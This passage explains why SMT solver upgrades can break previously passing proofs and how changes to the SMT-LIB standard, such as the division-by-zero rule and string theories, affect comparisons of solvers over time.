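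A solver can improve on average and still break old proofs. Suppose a new version solves 40 formulas that the old one could not but fails on 20 that the old one could, for a net gain of 20. A finished project contains only formulas that the old version solved, because its developers rewrote everything else until it passed, so the upgrade can only add failures to that project. If each of 500 formulas had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of failing after an upgrade, the chance of at least one failure would be 92 per cent.

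Because of this selection effect, complaints about upgrades are weak evidence that solvers have stopped improving, but better evidence that much of their success on quantified formulas depends on the order in which they search.

### Changes to the standard

Like the correction of 2011, version 2.6 of the SMT-LIB standard, released in 2017, changed which answers are correct. Earlier versions did not specify the result of dividing a bit-vector by zero, so a solver could use any value. Version 2.6 fixed the result as the largest number the bit-vector can hold. For 4-bit numbers, the formula "x divided by 0 equals 3" was satisfiable under the old rule but is now unsatisfiable, because the result has to be 15. A solver from 2012 that answers "satisfiable" would be wrong under the current standard, even though its answer was correct under the standard of its time. The standard still does not specify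 the result of dividing an integer or a real number by zero.

Strings had no official theory until 2020. Before that, solvers had their own versions of string operations, which differed in name and sometimes in meaning. The 2018 competition included a logic of strings and integers only as an experiment, and Schurr and colleagues left many of its results out of their database because they could not match them to current problems. Comparisons of string solvers from before 2020 are therefore less reliable than those for linear arithmetic, where the meaning of formulas has stayed the same.

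Other changes affected which solvers could take part rather than the answers. A new input language in 2010 forced developers to rewrite their solvers' parsers, and half of the 2009 entrants never returned. Weber and colleagues started their comparison with the 2010 solvers because of this change. Version 3 of the language will also be substantially different, so a similar break may follow. Version 2.7, which SMT-LIB released in February 2025, added a theory of maps and more flexible types, but the 2026 competition still used version 2.6.
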